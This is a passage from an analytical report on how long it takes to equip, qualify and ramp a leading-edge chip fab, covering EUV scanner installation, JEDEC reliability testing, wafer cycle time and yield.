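Koike had an obvious interest in praising the project, but if the claim is right, other EUV scanners have taken longer. The dates suggest that assembling the machine took only a few weeks and that most of the time went into getting it to work. After printing a first pattern, the scanner still has to meet its specification for accuracy and speed before it is ready for production.

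ASML's newest EUV scanners, called high-NA, have larger optics that can print finer detail. Intel received the first one in December 2023. Braun's *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* reports that engineers assembled it in just under five months, and Intel said that calibration began in April 2024. The job was expected to occupy 250 engineers for about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, which would be about 125 person-years if they all worked on it full time.

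The production version seems to have taken less time to install and qualify. ASML had shipped the first one by 23 July 2025, almost certainly to Intel, according to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that by 16 December Intel had finished its acceptance tests, which check that a tool meets the contract's terms for performance, accuracy and output. Installation, calibration and testing together took about as long as assembly alone had taken for the earlier version.

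| Tool | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | Start of installation | Installed | Several weeks |
| EUV scanner, Rapidus | Delivery, Dec 2024 | First pattern, Apr 2025 | 3–4 months |
| First high-NA scanner, Intel | Delivery, Dec 2023 | Assembled, Apr 2024 | Just under 5 months |
| First high-NA production scanner | Shipment, by Jul 2025 | Accepted, Dec 2025 | At least 5 months |

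### Two thousand tools

Fitting out a fab with 2,000 tools requires about 100,000 connections, an estimate based on an Exyte talk reported in Semiconductor Digest. The article's total of "over 50,000" is correct, but its averages imply about twice that number.

TSMC installed 1,300 tools at Fab 18 in eight months. At 50 connections per tool, that is about 270 connections a day. At the same pace, equipping a fab with 2,000 tools would take just over 12 months. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) similarly gives about a year as the normal time to equip a cleanroom. If each tool took four weeks to install, crews would be working on about 150 tools at any one time.

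The engineering company Arcadis counted more than 850,000 work hours on tool installation for a memory maker in the US, according to its *Supporting Tool Installation for a semi-conductor leader*. That is about a year's work for 425 people. Even if the memory maker's project was smaller than a large fab, this is little compared with the 30–40 million hours needed to construct one. Tool installation needs fewer people than construction, but a larger share of them are specialists.

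Owners install tools in waves. The dock and the clean route can take only a limited number of crates a day, suppliers deliver over many months, and each wave needs installers and a share of the utilities. Owners also have little reason to pay for the last thousand tools before the first few hundred have produced a working chip.

The order of the waves matters a great deal because without a working implanter, every wafer stops at the first implant, however many etchers are ready. If a process needs 100 kinds of tool, each with an independent 99% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all 100 are ready by then is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Unlike a newcomer, a company with another fab nearby may be able to send wafers there for the missing step, but it risks contaminating them on the way.

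Owners try to complete one small line first, with at least one tool of every kind, and add more of each later. Rapidus started this way, powering up a pilot line of more than 200 tools on 1 April 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rapidus Starts Path to Advanced Chipmaking in Japan* (2025). A large fab has about ten times as many tools, but these were enough to begin work on the process. TrendForce later reported that the first test wafers had reached electrical testing.

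At Fab 18's pace, installing 200 tools would take five or six weeks instead of the year that 2,000 need. The real difference is smaller, because 200 tools of many kinds are harder to install than 200 of a few kinds, and the line can't run until its last tool is ready. Still, a small first line could let process engineers start perhaps six months before the fab has all its tools.

If a line has only one tool of each kind, any breakdown stops it. Robinson, in *Setup Time, Tool Qualification, and Cycle Time*, estimates that qualifying a second tool for a step cuts the average time a wafer spends there by about half, mostly because wafers no longer have to wait whenever one machine has a problem. The second wave of tools is therefore best used to duplicate those that wafers visit most often or that break down most.

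### ASML's fast shipments

During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML got scanners into production sooner through "fast shipments", which skipped some factory tests. ASML normally tests a finished scanner at its factory in the Netherlands for two weeks to a month, then takes it apart for shipping, according to Hetzner (2022), in *Chipmakers cut corners to accelerate production as semiconductor crunch enters 2nd year*. The customer tests it again after installation. With a fast shipment, the final tests and formal acceptance took place at the customer's fab, which left "only one acceptance test", according to Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive.

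Estimates of the time saved range from "a couple of weeks" (*ASML sales boom continues as Intel places high-NA order*, 2022) to as much as a month (*ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*, Optics & Photonics News, 2022). Part of the saving only made up for time that ASML's factory was losing to late parts.

Customers used the option widely. ASML couldn't count a sale until the customer had accepted the machine, so fast shipments delayed some of its revenue. In July 2022, ASML (2022) expected them to push about €2.8 billion into the following year, up from an earlier estimate of €1 billion. By the end of the year, ASML put the figure at about €3.1 billion, equal to 15% of the sales it recorded for 2022. These sums cover only the machines still awaiting acceptance at the end of the year, so the total value of fast shipments was probably higher.

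Under this practice, ASML had to wait longer to record its revenue, and the customer took on the risk of delay. A fault that ASML would have found in its own factory, with its experts and spare parts at hand, could now turn up in a distant cleanroom.

If skipping the factory tests saves three weeks and one scanner in ten arrives with a fault that takes six weeks to repair on site, the average scanner would be ready 2.4 weeks sooner (3 − 0.1 × 6). A fab that can use each scanner as soon as it is ready would benefit. But a fab that needs ten working scanners before it can start would have a 65% chance of at least one such fault, and its full set would be ready about a week later on average than with the tests. This may be why fast shipments suited the shortage, when many customers were adding machines to fabs that were already running.

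ASML used a related method for Intel's first high-NA scanner. It tested the modules separately and shipped them straight to Oregon, where engineers assembled the whole machine for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool*. This avoided assembling the machine in the Netherlands and taking it apart again, but any faults in how the modules worked together would appear only at Intel.

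ASML is reducing its tests again. In July 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the time to build and test an EUV scanner would fall from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly through less testing, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. He said quality would not suffer and customers were open to the change. The time saved comes before shipping, so installation won't be any shorter, but the faster build would let ASML make about 40% more scanners in the same factory space if nothing else held it back.

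### Waits set by physics and waits for people

Separating delays caused by the machine itself from time spent waiting for someone to attend to it helps show how much time automation could save.

Pumping air out of a chamber is quick. With a pump that removes S litres a second from a chamber of V litres,

**time = (V ÷ S) × ln(starting pressure ÷ final pressure)**

A pump that removes 10 litres a second would bring a 100-litre chamber down to a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure in about two minutes. After that, the pressure depends mainly on how fast water comes off the walls. That rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, so a chamber that reaches a certain pressure after one hour needs about 10 hours to reach a tenth of it and 100 hours, or about four days, to reach a hundredth. Heating speeds this up, as it does with gas pipes.

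Thermal stabilisation matters most in scanners, where a part that is still warming up is also still growing. The time heat takes to spread through a solid part is roughly

**time ≈ thickness² ÷ thermal diffusivity**

where diffusivity is a measure of how readily heat moves through the material. For stainless steel it is about 4 square millimetres per second. A part 5 centimetres thick settles in about 10 minutes, and one 50 centimetres thick needs about 17 hours. Thinner parts and materials that barely expand can reduce the wait, so it is a current-method minimum.

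Particle tests take hours, and the owner's tolerance for risk sets their minimum length, because it determines how many clean wafers the owner wants to see before trusting the tool. Figures for tools already in service suggest how short the whole sequence can be. After an unexpected failure of the vacuum system, cleaning, recovery and requalification take 6–7 hours of extra work per tool, according to Edwards' *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time*. Edwards makes vacuum pumps and sells monitoring for them, so it has no reason to understate the time lost to failures. A new tool needs longer, because its surfaces hold more water and nobody has yet found its faults.

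For an ordinary tool, these waits probably total a few days to a week. The remaining weeks go to manual work and to waiting for specialists, who may be busy with the next tool or in another country. TSMC has said its first Arizona fab had too few of these specialists.

### What could be automated

Much of the hookup can happen before the tool arrives. Crews can run pipes and cables to the tool's future position and leave only short final connections, if the supplier's drawings are exact. Prefabricated modules also help. For a project in Malaysia, a workshop in Singapore made more than 1,000 modules from designs drawn in India, according to Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects*. Exyte gives no figure for the time saved. Even so, preparing the hookup in advance is the most dependable of the methods, because builders already do it.

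Robotic welding would have limited benefit because pipefitters already use orbital welders, which clamp around a tube and carry the arc around the joint automatically. Workers still have to cut the tube, get it into a crowded space, line it up, fill it with clean gas and inspect the result. A robot could do this work fairly easily at a workshop bench, where the tubes are brought to it, but in the sub-fab it would have to climb around pipes that other crews had recently installed.

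Automatic calibration could save more time. Suppose a tool needs 30 rounds of adjustment, each with a one-hour test followed by an average wait of seven hours for an engineer to look at the result and choose the next setting. Calibration then takes 240 hours, or 10 days. Software that chose the next setting immediately would cut this to 30 hours. The gain disappears in any round where someone has to open the chamber and replace a part, because the tool then has to cool, pump down and pass its particle tests again.

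Remote diagnosis lets one specialist help several fabs without travelling, and a capable AI system with access to the supplier's records could give every installation team expert advice at any hour. Such advice would be most valuable for rare faults that only a few people know how to trace. Someone still has to be on site with the right part, and chipmakers are reluctant to let outside companies see data from their tools.

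AI could also plan the order of the work. Mark Mak, a project manager at Exyte, expects it to generate installation sequences, predict delays and reschedule the tasks that follow. McKinsey estimated about a decade ago that better planning and tracking could shorten the start-up of a new process by 20%, which would cut two months from the baseline's 10. Both companies sell this kind of help, and neither Mak's forecast nor McKinsey's estimate comes from a controlled comparison.

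Suppose these methods together cut the time for an ordinary tool from eight weeks to two. The first complete line would still have to wait for its EUV scanner. Rapidus needed more than three months to get its scanner to print a pattern, and acceptance tests would take further weeks. As a rough estimate, the baseline's 10 months might fall to five, and the total from 48 months to 43. Going much below five months would require a scanner that arrives in fewer pieces or aligns itself. The scanner would also have to arrive on time, and ASML expects to make only about 65 standard EUV machines for the whole world in 2026.

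## Qualifying the process and testing reliability

Once the first complete line of tools is running, engineers have to show that the whole sequence of steps makes chips that work and last. The 48-month baseline allows six months for this. The longest standard test takes about six weeks, and an owner willing to risk scrapping some wafers can start production while it runs.

Process qualification, unlike tool qualification, checks finished chips. A process can pass with a mediocre yield, as long as the chips that work are fast and durable enough to sell. The fab can raise the yield later, during the ramp. Intel was still facing criticism for poor yields on its 18A process in June 2026, months after volume production began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production* (2026).

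### Test chips and memory arrays

Engineers qualify a process with special test chips before they use it for customers' products. *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (Shauly, 2025) describes how Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, does this. The main test chip, called the technology qualification vehicle, contains single transistors and wires for measuring wear, along with samples of circuits that customers will use. It also has patterns that test the design rules, for example by placing two features closer together than the rules allow to measure the margin. Engineers cut some chips open and photograph about 20 cross-sections under an electron microscope.

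Part of the chip consists of large blocks of static memory (SRAM), in which faults are easy to locate. Each one-bit memory cell usually has six transistors, so testing a 256-megabit block checks about 1.6 billion transistors. The blocks have grown with each node, from 2 megabits at 180 nanometres to 512 megabits at 16 nanometres.

A14's yield of close to 90% in July 2026 was for a memory block of this kind. TSMC also reported that a test chip resembling a real product had reached close to 90% of device performance, presumably meaning 90% of the target. Customers' chips could have a much lower yield than the memory block. If faults fell at random, a chip with ten times the block's area would have a yield of about 35% (0.9^10).

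### Risk production and customer approval

Customers start work long before qualification ends, using the foundry's design rules and computer models of the transistors to design their own test chips. By July, customers were sending A14 designs to TSMC ahead of schedule. In October, C.C. Wei said that more customers were taking part in A14 than in N2 at the same stage and that risk production was still on schedule, according to 张雅琦.

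In risk production, a fab makes small numbers of full wafers on a standard production line to measure defects, performance and variation. Kevin O'Buckley, who ran Intel's foundry services, said that by this point the company is freezing the process and customers have confirmed that it is good enough for their products (TechPowerUp, 2025). The remaining risk is in going from hundreds of chips a day to hundreds of thousands.

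Tom's Hardware puts the usual gap between risk production and mass production at 12 to 24 months for advanced processors. The gap can be shorter, as with 18A, which O'Buckley spoke about in the spring of 2025 and Intel started producing in volume late that year. A variant of an existing process should also move faster. Intel (2026) announced in June that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A that uses the same design rules, had entered risk production.

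These gaps are longer than the baseline's six months on the critical path because much of the work on a new node happens before the new fab is ready, often at another site.

Customer approval depends on trust as well as test results. Wei told analysts in July that a customer has to understand the technology and try it on test chips before TSMC prepares the capacity. Terafab's owners will also be its main customers, so they could decide for themselves how much proof they need.

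### The standard tests

Most chipmakers base their reliability tests on standards from JEDEC, an industry association. JEDEC divides process qualification into two levels. Level 1 uses specially designed structures to find out how chips made with the process wear out. Level 2 uses a working test chip to show that the process is reliable enough for its intended uses.

The structures in level 1 wear out in several ways. In electromigration, the current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens. Insulating layers can break down after a long time under voltage, and charge trapped in a transistor can change the voltage at which it switches. Engineers measure how quickly each kind of damage develops under several levels of stress and use the results to estimate how long the structures would last in normal operation.

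These are the main tests for finished chips in JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018). A lot is a batch of wafers that go through the fab together.

| Test | Conditions | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot operation | At least 125°C, maximum rated voltage | 3 lots of 77 | 1,000 hours |
| Early failures | At least 125°C, maximum rated voltage | Depends on the target | 48–168 hours |
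| Cool operation | At most 50°C, maximum rated voltage | 1 lot of 32 | 1,000 hours |
| Hot storage | At least 150°C | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours |
| Humidity | 85°C, 85% relative humidity, maximum rated voltage | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours |
| Temperature cycling | From −55°C to 125°C and back | 3 lots of 25 | 700 cycles |

The hot operating test was the same in JEDEC's 2009 and 2018 editions, although chips changed greatly in between. JEDEC (2025) has since issued a newer edition.

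To pass that test, all 231 chips must survive. If 1% of all chips were weak enough to fail, the chance of finding none among 231 would be 0.99^231, or just under 10%. Passing therefore gives about 90% confidence that no more than 1% of chips are that weak. This is a modest guarantee for someone buying 100,000 processors, since 1% would be 1,000 failures.

Stronger proof of reliability requires testing many more chips. A company has to test 9,163 chips without a failure to show, with only 60% confidence, that no more than 100 in a million fail early. Shauly gives a minimum of 2,400 chips for automotive qualification and says more than 5,000 is typical. JEDEC, however, allows a sample one-third the usual size for a single unique and expensive component.

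### Ageing a chip in six weeks

A test of 1,000 hours takes just under six weeks, but it can stand for years of use because heat speeds up many kinds of wear. The Arrhenius equation gives the size of the effect:

**speed-up = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ use temperature − 1 ÷ test temperature)]**

Here E is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms or charges must overcome for the damage to occur, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. Both temperatures are in kelvins.

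For example, a chip might run at 55°C (328 K) and be tested at 125°C (398 K), with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. E ÷ k is about 8,120, and the difference between 1/328 and 1/398 is 0.000536. Their product is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. The chip therefore ages about 78 times as fast in the test, so 1,000 hours of testing represent about 78,000 hours of normal use, or about nine years.

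The result depends heavily on both the assumed activation energy and the temperature in use. JEDEC notes that at an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts, the speed-up is only about 12 and the test represents 1.4 years. At the original 0.7 electronvolts, if the processor runs at 85°C, as a heavily loaded AI chip might, the speed-up is about 10 and the test represents just over a year.

Raising the voltage speeds up aging further, especially the breakdown of insulators. If a higher voltage multiplied the 78-fold speedup by four, nine years of wear would take about 250 hours, or ten days. The maximum rated voltage in the standard test is usually only 5–10% above normal, but JEDEC allows higher voltages where engineers understand how voltage affects the damage.

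How long a test should run also depends on the required lifetime. Shauly says that 100,000 hours (11.4 years) is a common target for consumer products, though chip designers often accept seven years or even five. At a speed-up of 78, testing for 100,000 hours of use would take 1,280 hours, and testing for five years would take 560. The standard 1,000 hours is therefore partly a convention. JEDEC warns that passing doesn't prove a chip will last as long as a particular use requires, which is why companies also need the level 1 results.

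### Why much hotter tests mislead

According to the Arrhenius equation, a test at 200°C would age the chip in the first example nearly 2,000 times as fast and cover nine years in about 40 hours. But the equation describes one kind of damage at a time, and a chip at 200°C fails in different ways from one at 55°C.

Some failures appear only in the hotter test. For example, JEDEC warns that at very high temperatures in the hot storage test, atoms of one metal can spread into an adjoining metal faster than they are replaced, leaving holes behind. Packaging materials can also soften, and a powered chip leaks more current as it warms, which heats it further. A company that relied on the hotter test might spend months fixing a fault that would not occur in normal use.

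Extra heat can also hide faults. Mechanical tension left over from manufacturing can crack metal wires, but above about 180°C the tension relaxes and the cracks may not form. Damage from fast-moving electrons lodging in a transistor's insulation can be worse when the chip is cool, which is the reason for the separate test at 50°C or below.

A well-understood hotter test can save a lot of time. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* runs at 130°C, while the older test runs at 85°C. For parts that absorb all the moisture they can hold within 24 hours, 96 hours (four days) of HAST equal at least 1,000 hours (about six weeks) of the older test. For chips that connect through a grid of solder balls, JEDEC suggests a milder version that takes 11 days at 110°C.

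### What could be shortened

Running the tests in parallel is the simplest way to save time. The tests in the table would take about 27 weeks if run one after another, assuming two temperature cycles an hour, but take six weeks in parallel. Most of them need separate chips, because JEDEC doesn't allow reuse after a destructive test, but a few hundred extra chips cost little compared with a five-month delay. Companies can already run the tests in parallel, so AI would add little to this saving.

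Reusing earlier results can also reduce the work. Once a process has passed, JEDEC lets a new product made with it qualify with one lot instead of three. But the test chips must come from the site that will make the product. A new production line also needs its own qualification, though results from an identical fab can reduce the number of tests.

AI might help more by predicting failures from early drift. Suppose a transistor's switching voltage shifts by 2% in the first 100 hours, and the circuit fails when the shift reaches 10%. If the shift grows in proportion to time raised to the power 0.2, the circuit fails after 312,500 hours, or 36 years. If the power is 0.25, it fails after 62,500 hours, or seven years. Better models and more precise measurements could narrow that range. They would be less useful for sudden failures, such as when an insulator seems sound until it breaks down. A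 new process also has no history of failures to learn from.

An owner can also start customers' wafers before the tests finish. A leading-edge wafer spends months in the fab, so if production starts on the first day of the 1,000-hour test, the result will arrive before the first wafers are finished. No customer has to accept an untested process, and the owner risks only the cost of the wafers.

That risk can be worth taking. Six weeks of production at 5,000 wafers a month is about 7,000 wafers, worth $70 million at an assumed cost of $10,000 each. If the owner has already spent $10 billion on the fab, six weeks of interest at 8% costs about $90 million. On these figures, starting early pays unless the chance of scrapping all the wafers is above 56%, even without counting the profit from earlier sales.

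Shipping chips before the tests end moves the risk to the customer. A data-centre operator can replace a failed processor fairly easily and may plan to retire it within five years anyway, whereas a carmaker might have to recall thousands of vehicles. Standards allow for such differences. JEDEC recommends that suppliers and customers agree on the sampling plan, and guidelines from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2021) let manufacturers vary sample sizes to reduce cost while keeping reliability reasonable.

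| Wait | Kind of minimum | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a chip to the test temperature | Physical, but only seconds or minutes | Nothing worth changing |
| Test wafers passing through the line | Mostly current-method | Faster processing and less queuing |
| Humidity and temperature-cycling tests | Current-method | Harsher tests that cause the same failures |
| Hot operating test | Risk-set | Higher voltage, a shorter required lifetime or trusted predictions |
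| Customer approval | Risk-set | Earlier test chips or a customer who accepts more risk |

If the baseline's six months include the full six-week test, overlapping the test with production would reduce qualification to about four and a half months. A failed test would add more time than this overlap saves, because engineers would have to find the cause, change the process, make new wafers and restart the 1,000-hour test. If making the wafers took three months, one failure would add at least four and a half months, so AI could save more time by finding a weakness before the test than by shortening the test.

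## How long a wafer takes to pass through the factory

A leading-edge wafer usually takes three to four months to pass through a fab. Tools work on its batch for about a fifth to a third of that time. The batch spends much of the rest waiting, and a fab can cut the waiting sharply by leaving expensive tools idle some of the time.

### Cycle time and raw process time

Cycle time is the time a wafer takes to go from its first process step to its last. It consists of processing, waiting and transport, according to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026). The time spent on processing is called the raw process time. Wafers travel in lots, usually 25 to a sealed carrier, and fabs normally measure cycle time for the whole lot.

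The X-factor is the ratio of cycle time to raw process time. In a fab running at 3X, lots spend two hours queueing or in transit for every hour in a tool (FabTime, a newsletter on fab cycle times, 2007). The more common measure is days per mask layer, which is cycle time divided by the number of layers.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before fabs used EUV in volume, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 days at the best fabs. Chipmakers keep their figures secret, but the pace seems to have changed little since then. Van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025) reports that Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process, which is 1.2 to 1.5 days per layer if there are 80 to 100 layers. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives four to six months for fabrication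 and packaging combined.

At 1.2 days per layer, a chip with 80 layers takes 96 days. If that is three times the raw process time (3X), the raw process time is 32 days, or 9.6 hours per layer. A SemiWiki forum contributor calculated a range of 5 to 16 hours from published figures.

Fabs can rush a few priority lots, called hot lots, by moving them to the front of every queue. At 0.6 days per layer, a hot lot would take 48 days. Rushing the replacement wafers after a failed reliability test would therefore save 48 days compared with running them as ordinary lots. Staff can cut the time further, to about 1.2X or 38 days in this example, by carrying lots by hand from tool to tool. FabTime warns that this works for only one or two lots at a time, because more would get in each other's way. Every hot lot also makes the ordinary lots wait longer.

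### Little's law

The number of wafers inside a fab follows from a simple rule called Little's law:

**wafers in progress = wafers started per month × cycle time in months**

A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of 96 days (3.2 months) has about 64,000 wafers in progress, in some 2,560 carriers. Halving the cycle time would halve the number of wafers in progress but leave steady output at 20,000 a month. The fab would get its first finished wafers sooner, along with the result of each of the many trials needed to ramp up yield.

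### Why wafers wait

Some of the waiting comes from batching. A furnace may hold four lots at once, and the first to arrive waits for the others unless the fab runs the furnace partly empty. If suitable lots arrive every two hours, the first waits six hours and the average wait is three. When the furnace finishes, the four lots, 100 wafers in all, reach the next tool together and form another queue.

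Wafers also return to the same kinds of tools for layer after layer, so a lot on its fifth layer competes for the same tools as one on its sixtieth. When a tool breaks down, lots pile up in front of it, and after the repair they all move on to the next tool at once.

*Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of these delays for 22 lots at a Seagate factory. The lots took 10 to 46 days, with an average of 23. Processing made up 20% of the total time and queueing 29%. The other 51% included transport, loading, rework and holds, in which staff stop a lot, often to investigate a possible fault. The factory uses 200-millimetre wafers and isn't leading-edge, so the proportions may differ at a fab like TSMC's. But they suggest that a scheduler that eliminated all queueing could still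 leave most of the cycle time.

Holds matter especially for a new process, because engineers don't yet know which odd measurements are harmless. INFICON's *Commonly Reported Wafer Fab Cycle Time Contributors* reports that fabs now mention holds more often than they used to. AI could shorten holds by assessing a suspect measurement in minutes, when the lot might otherwise wait overnight for an engineer.

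### Kingman's approximation

Queues grow much faster than the workload. For a single machine, Kingman's approximation gives the average wait:

**wait ≈ [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(a² + s²) ÷ 2] × average processing time**

Here u is utilisation, the share of available time in which the machine is busy. The terms a and s measure how irregular the arrivals and processing times are, each as a standard deviation divided by its mean. If both equal 1 and processing takes an hour, the results are:

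| Utilisation | Average wait | Wait plus processing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 20 hours |

Raising a machine's utilization from 80% to 90% increases its output by an eighth but makes wafers wait 2.25 times as long, because the machine has less idle time to catch up after a breakdown or a burst of arrivals. Waits in fabs are usually shorter than the table suggests, since several identical tools can share one queue.

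Rahman and colleagues point out that fabs break the formula's assumptions, since wafers that keep returning to the same tools don't arrive independently. *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* nevertheless reports that a related model's predictions were within about 10% of the values observed at one facility, and Morrison (2006) found that formulas extended to cover tool failures worked well for IBM's 200-millimetre tools.

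Under the formula, a factory can shorten a queue without faster tools by lowering utilisation or by making the flow more regular, for example with software that predicts breakdowns or times the release of each lot. Halving the variability term at 90% utilisation would cut the wait from 9 hours to 4.5, almost as short as at 80% utilisation, with no loss of output.

### Buying speed with idle tools

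The other way is to start fewer wafers. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run at its raw process time. In the table, lowering utilisation from 90% to 50% cuts a lot's time at the tool to a fifth.

Running a fab at 50% utilisation instead of 90% is expensive once it has customers. A line with room for 5,000 wafers a month would start 2,500 instead of 4,500. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, the owner would give up $20 million of sales a month. To start 4,500 wafers a month at 50% utilisation, the owner would need 1.8 times as many tools.

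Moving wafers through quickly costs much less on a development line, because there are no customers' wafers to displace. The main expense is buying tools before production needs them. Financing an extra $1 billion of tools at 8% interest costs $80 million a year, which could be good value if the tools bring a $20 billion fab into production a few months sooner. Extra tools don't remove every delay, though. According to Semiconductor Engineering, cycle time is higher when a process is new and falls as it matures, presumably because new lines have more breakdowns and holds.

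### What the raw process time consists of

Even the raw process time contains a lot of hidden waiting, because each wafer has to sit in the carrier while the tool handles the rest of its lot. For a tool that takes wafers one after another,

**time for a lot = time for the first wafer + (wafers in the lot − 1) × interval between wafers**

Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a lot can spend 45 minutes at lithography even though each wafer needs only a minute under the scanner. That would fit a lot of 25 wafers in which the first takes 21 minutes to go through coating, baking, exposure and development, and the other 24 follow at one-minute intervals. On the same timing, a lot of 13 wafers would take 33 minutes, and a single wafer 21.

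At 45 minutes per step, a 1,000-step process has a raw process time of 31 days, close to the 32 in the example. Because many tools are quicker than lithography, a wafer travelling alone might average 10 minutes per step and would then need about seven days.

The individual operations are short, apart from those in furnaces. The times below are rough.

| Operation | Time | What sets it | Kind of minimum |
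|---|---|---|---|
| Batch furnace | Several hours for 100 wafers | Slow heating and cooling to avoid warping, and film growth | Current-method |
| Atomic layer deposition, 10-nanometre film | 5 minutes | About 100 cycles of 3 seconds | Current-method |
| EUV exposure | About 10 seconds of light | Light power and resist sensitivity | Current-method |
| Cleaning one wafer | 1–3 minutes | Chemical reactions and rinsing | Mostly current-method |
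| Transport | A few minutes per move | Distance and traffic | Current-method |
| Measurement | Minutes per wafer | How many points engineers want to check | Mostly risk-set |

These times have physical minima. Atoms need time to diffuse, for instance, and temperature limits how fast a film grows. More heat would speed up growth but also spread the implanted atoms that make the transistors work. There is more room to shorten exposure. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre takes 21 joules. If 2 watts of light reach the resist, exposure takes about 10 seconds, and doubling the power would halve that time.

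Transport adds up because each wafer moves so many times. At five minutes each, 1,000 moves take three and a half days. Some toolmakers combine deposition and etching in one machine, which removes both the trip and the queue between the two steps.

Removing steps can save more time than speeding them up. Before EUV, fabs made the finest patterns through several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching, and one such layer could need 60 operations. Lercel, of ASML, expected EUV to cut the cycle time at 7 nanometres by at least a month. ASML sells the scanners, but the mechanism is sound because one EUV exposure can replace several.

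### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, including the heating and cleaning steps that other fabs often do in batches. At the Hot Chips conference in 2025, it promised a cycle time of 50 days instead of 120, and 15 days for hot lots.

For a process with 1,000 steps, 15 days allows less than 22 minutes per step, including transport. A lot of 25 wafers that needs 45 minutes at each step couldn't meet that target even in an empty fab, so the hot lots would have to be much smaller. A wafer travelling alone would need seven days of processing and three and a half of transport, so it could meet the target if it hardly ever had to wait. The 50-day target allows 72 minutes per step, which is 1.6 times the raw process time for lots of 25 and 2.2 times for lots of 13.

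The 50 days may come from an old simulation. Slides by Ishimaru, of Rapidus, show a 40% cut in cycle time from processing every wafer singly, and a 60% cut if lots also shrink from 25 wafers to 13. A 60% cut would shorten 120 days to 48. The slides cite a 2000 paper by Atsuyoshi Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive, as the source of the simulation. Fabs have since switched many steps from batch to single-wafer tools, so converting the remaining steps would probably save less today.

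However, single-wafer tools can process fewer wafers per hour. A furnace that treats 100 wafers in five hours handles 20 an hour, while a tool that takes five minutes per wafer handles 12. Without extra tools, utilisation rises and longer queues can cancel the time saved. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* mentions lower throughput, higher cost and possibly longer cycle times among the drawbacks. The approach makes most sense for small orders, and Rapidus initially wants customers who need custom chips in small quantities, according to heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. It also suits experiments, because engineers can try a different temperature on each wafer, whereas a furnace needs a separate run for each temperature.

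Results from the pilot line do not yet confirm the claimed times. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that the line opened in April 2025 and that a prototype transistor showed the expected electrical behaviour that July. Wafers therefore got through at least the transistor steps in under four months, which an ordinary fab could match. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says the tools are now running and the company is testing how wafers travel between them. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Rapidus spokesperson called the company's research and development details confidential.

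Getting the process to work has been harder. Rapidus has working transistors but is reportedly having trouble combining them into memory cells, according to Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). On 3 December, the company postponed some of its advanced chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later, while others are still due by March 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Rapidus blamed customers' rising requirements for AI chips. Nikkei also reported problems with production technology and slow progress on the memory cells, according to 严格 and 刘晓敏's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026).

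In the 20 months between the line's opening and that announcement, Rapidus had time for about 12 successive 50-day trials, or five 120-day trials. Either its wafers have moved more slowly than promised or a dozen quick trials weren't enough. Even a measured 50 days on the pilot line would be weak evidence for single-wafer processing, because any fab is fast when nearly empty. The claim needs testing on a line full of customers' orders.

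## Yield ramp and the number of learning cycles it needs

A fab in volume production may still be scrapping a large share of its chips. Each round of changing the process and checking the result on new wafers can take more than three months. The 48-month baseline allows 12 months for the ramp, which is enough for only three rounds if they run one after another. Fabs can complete the ramp in that time because engineers run many trials at once and do much of the work before volume production begins.

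### Defect density and yield

Defect density is the average number of fatal faults per square centimetre of wafer. If faults fall at random and one is enough to ruin a chip, the Poisson formula gives the yield:

**yield = exp(−chip area × defect density)**

Area times defect density is the average number of faults per chip, and the exponential is the chance that a chip has none.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
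|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

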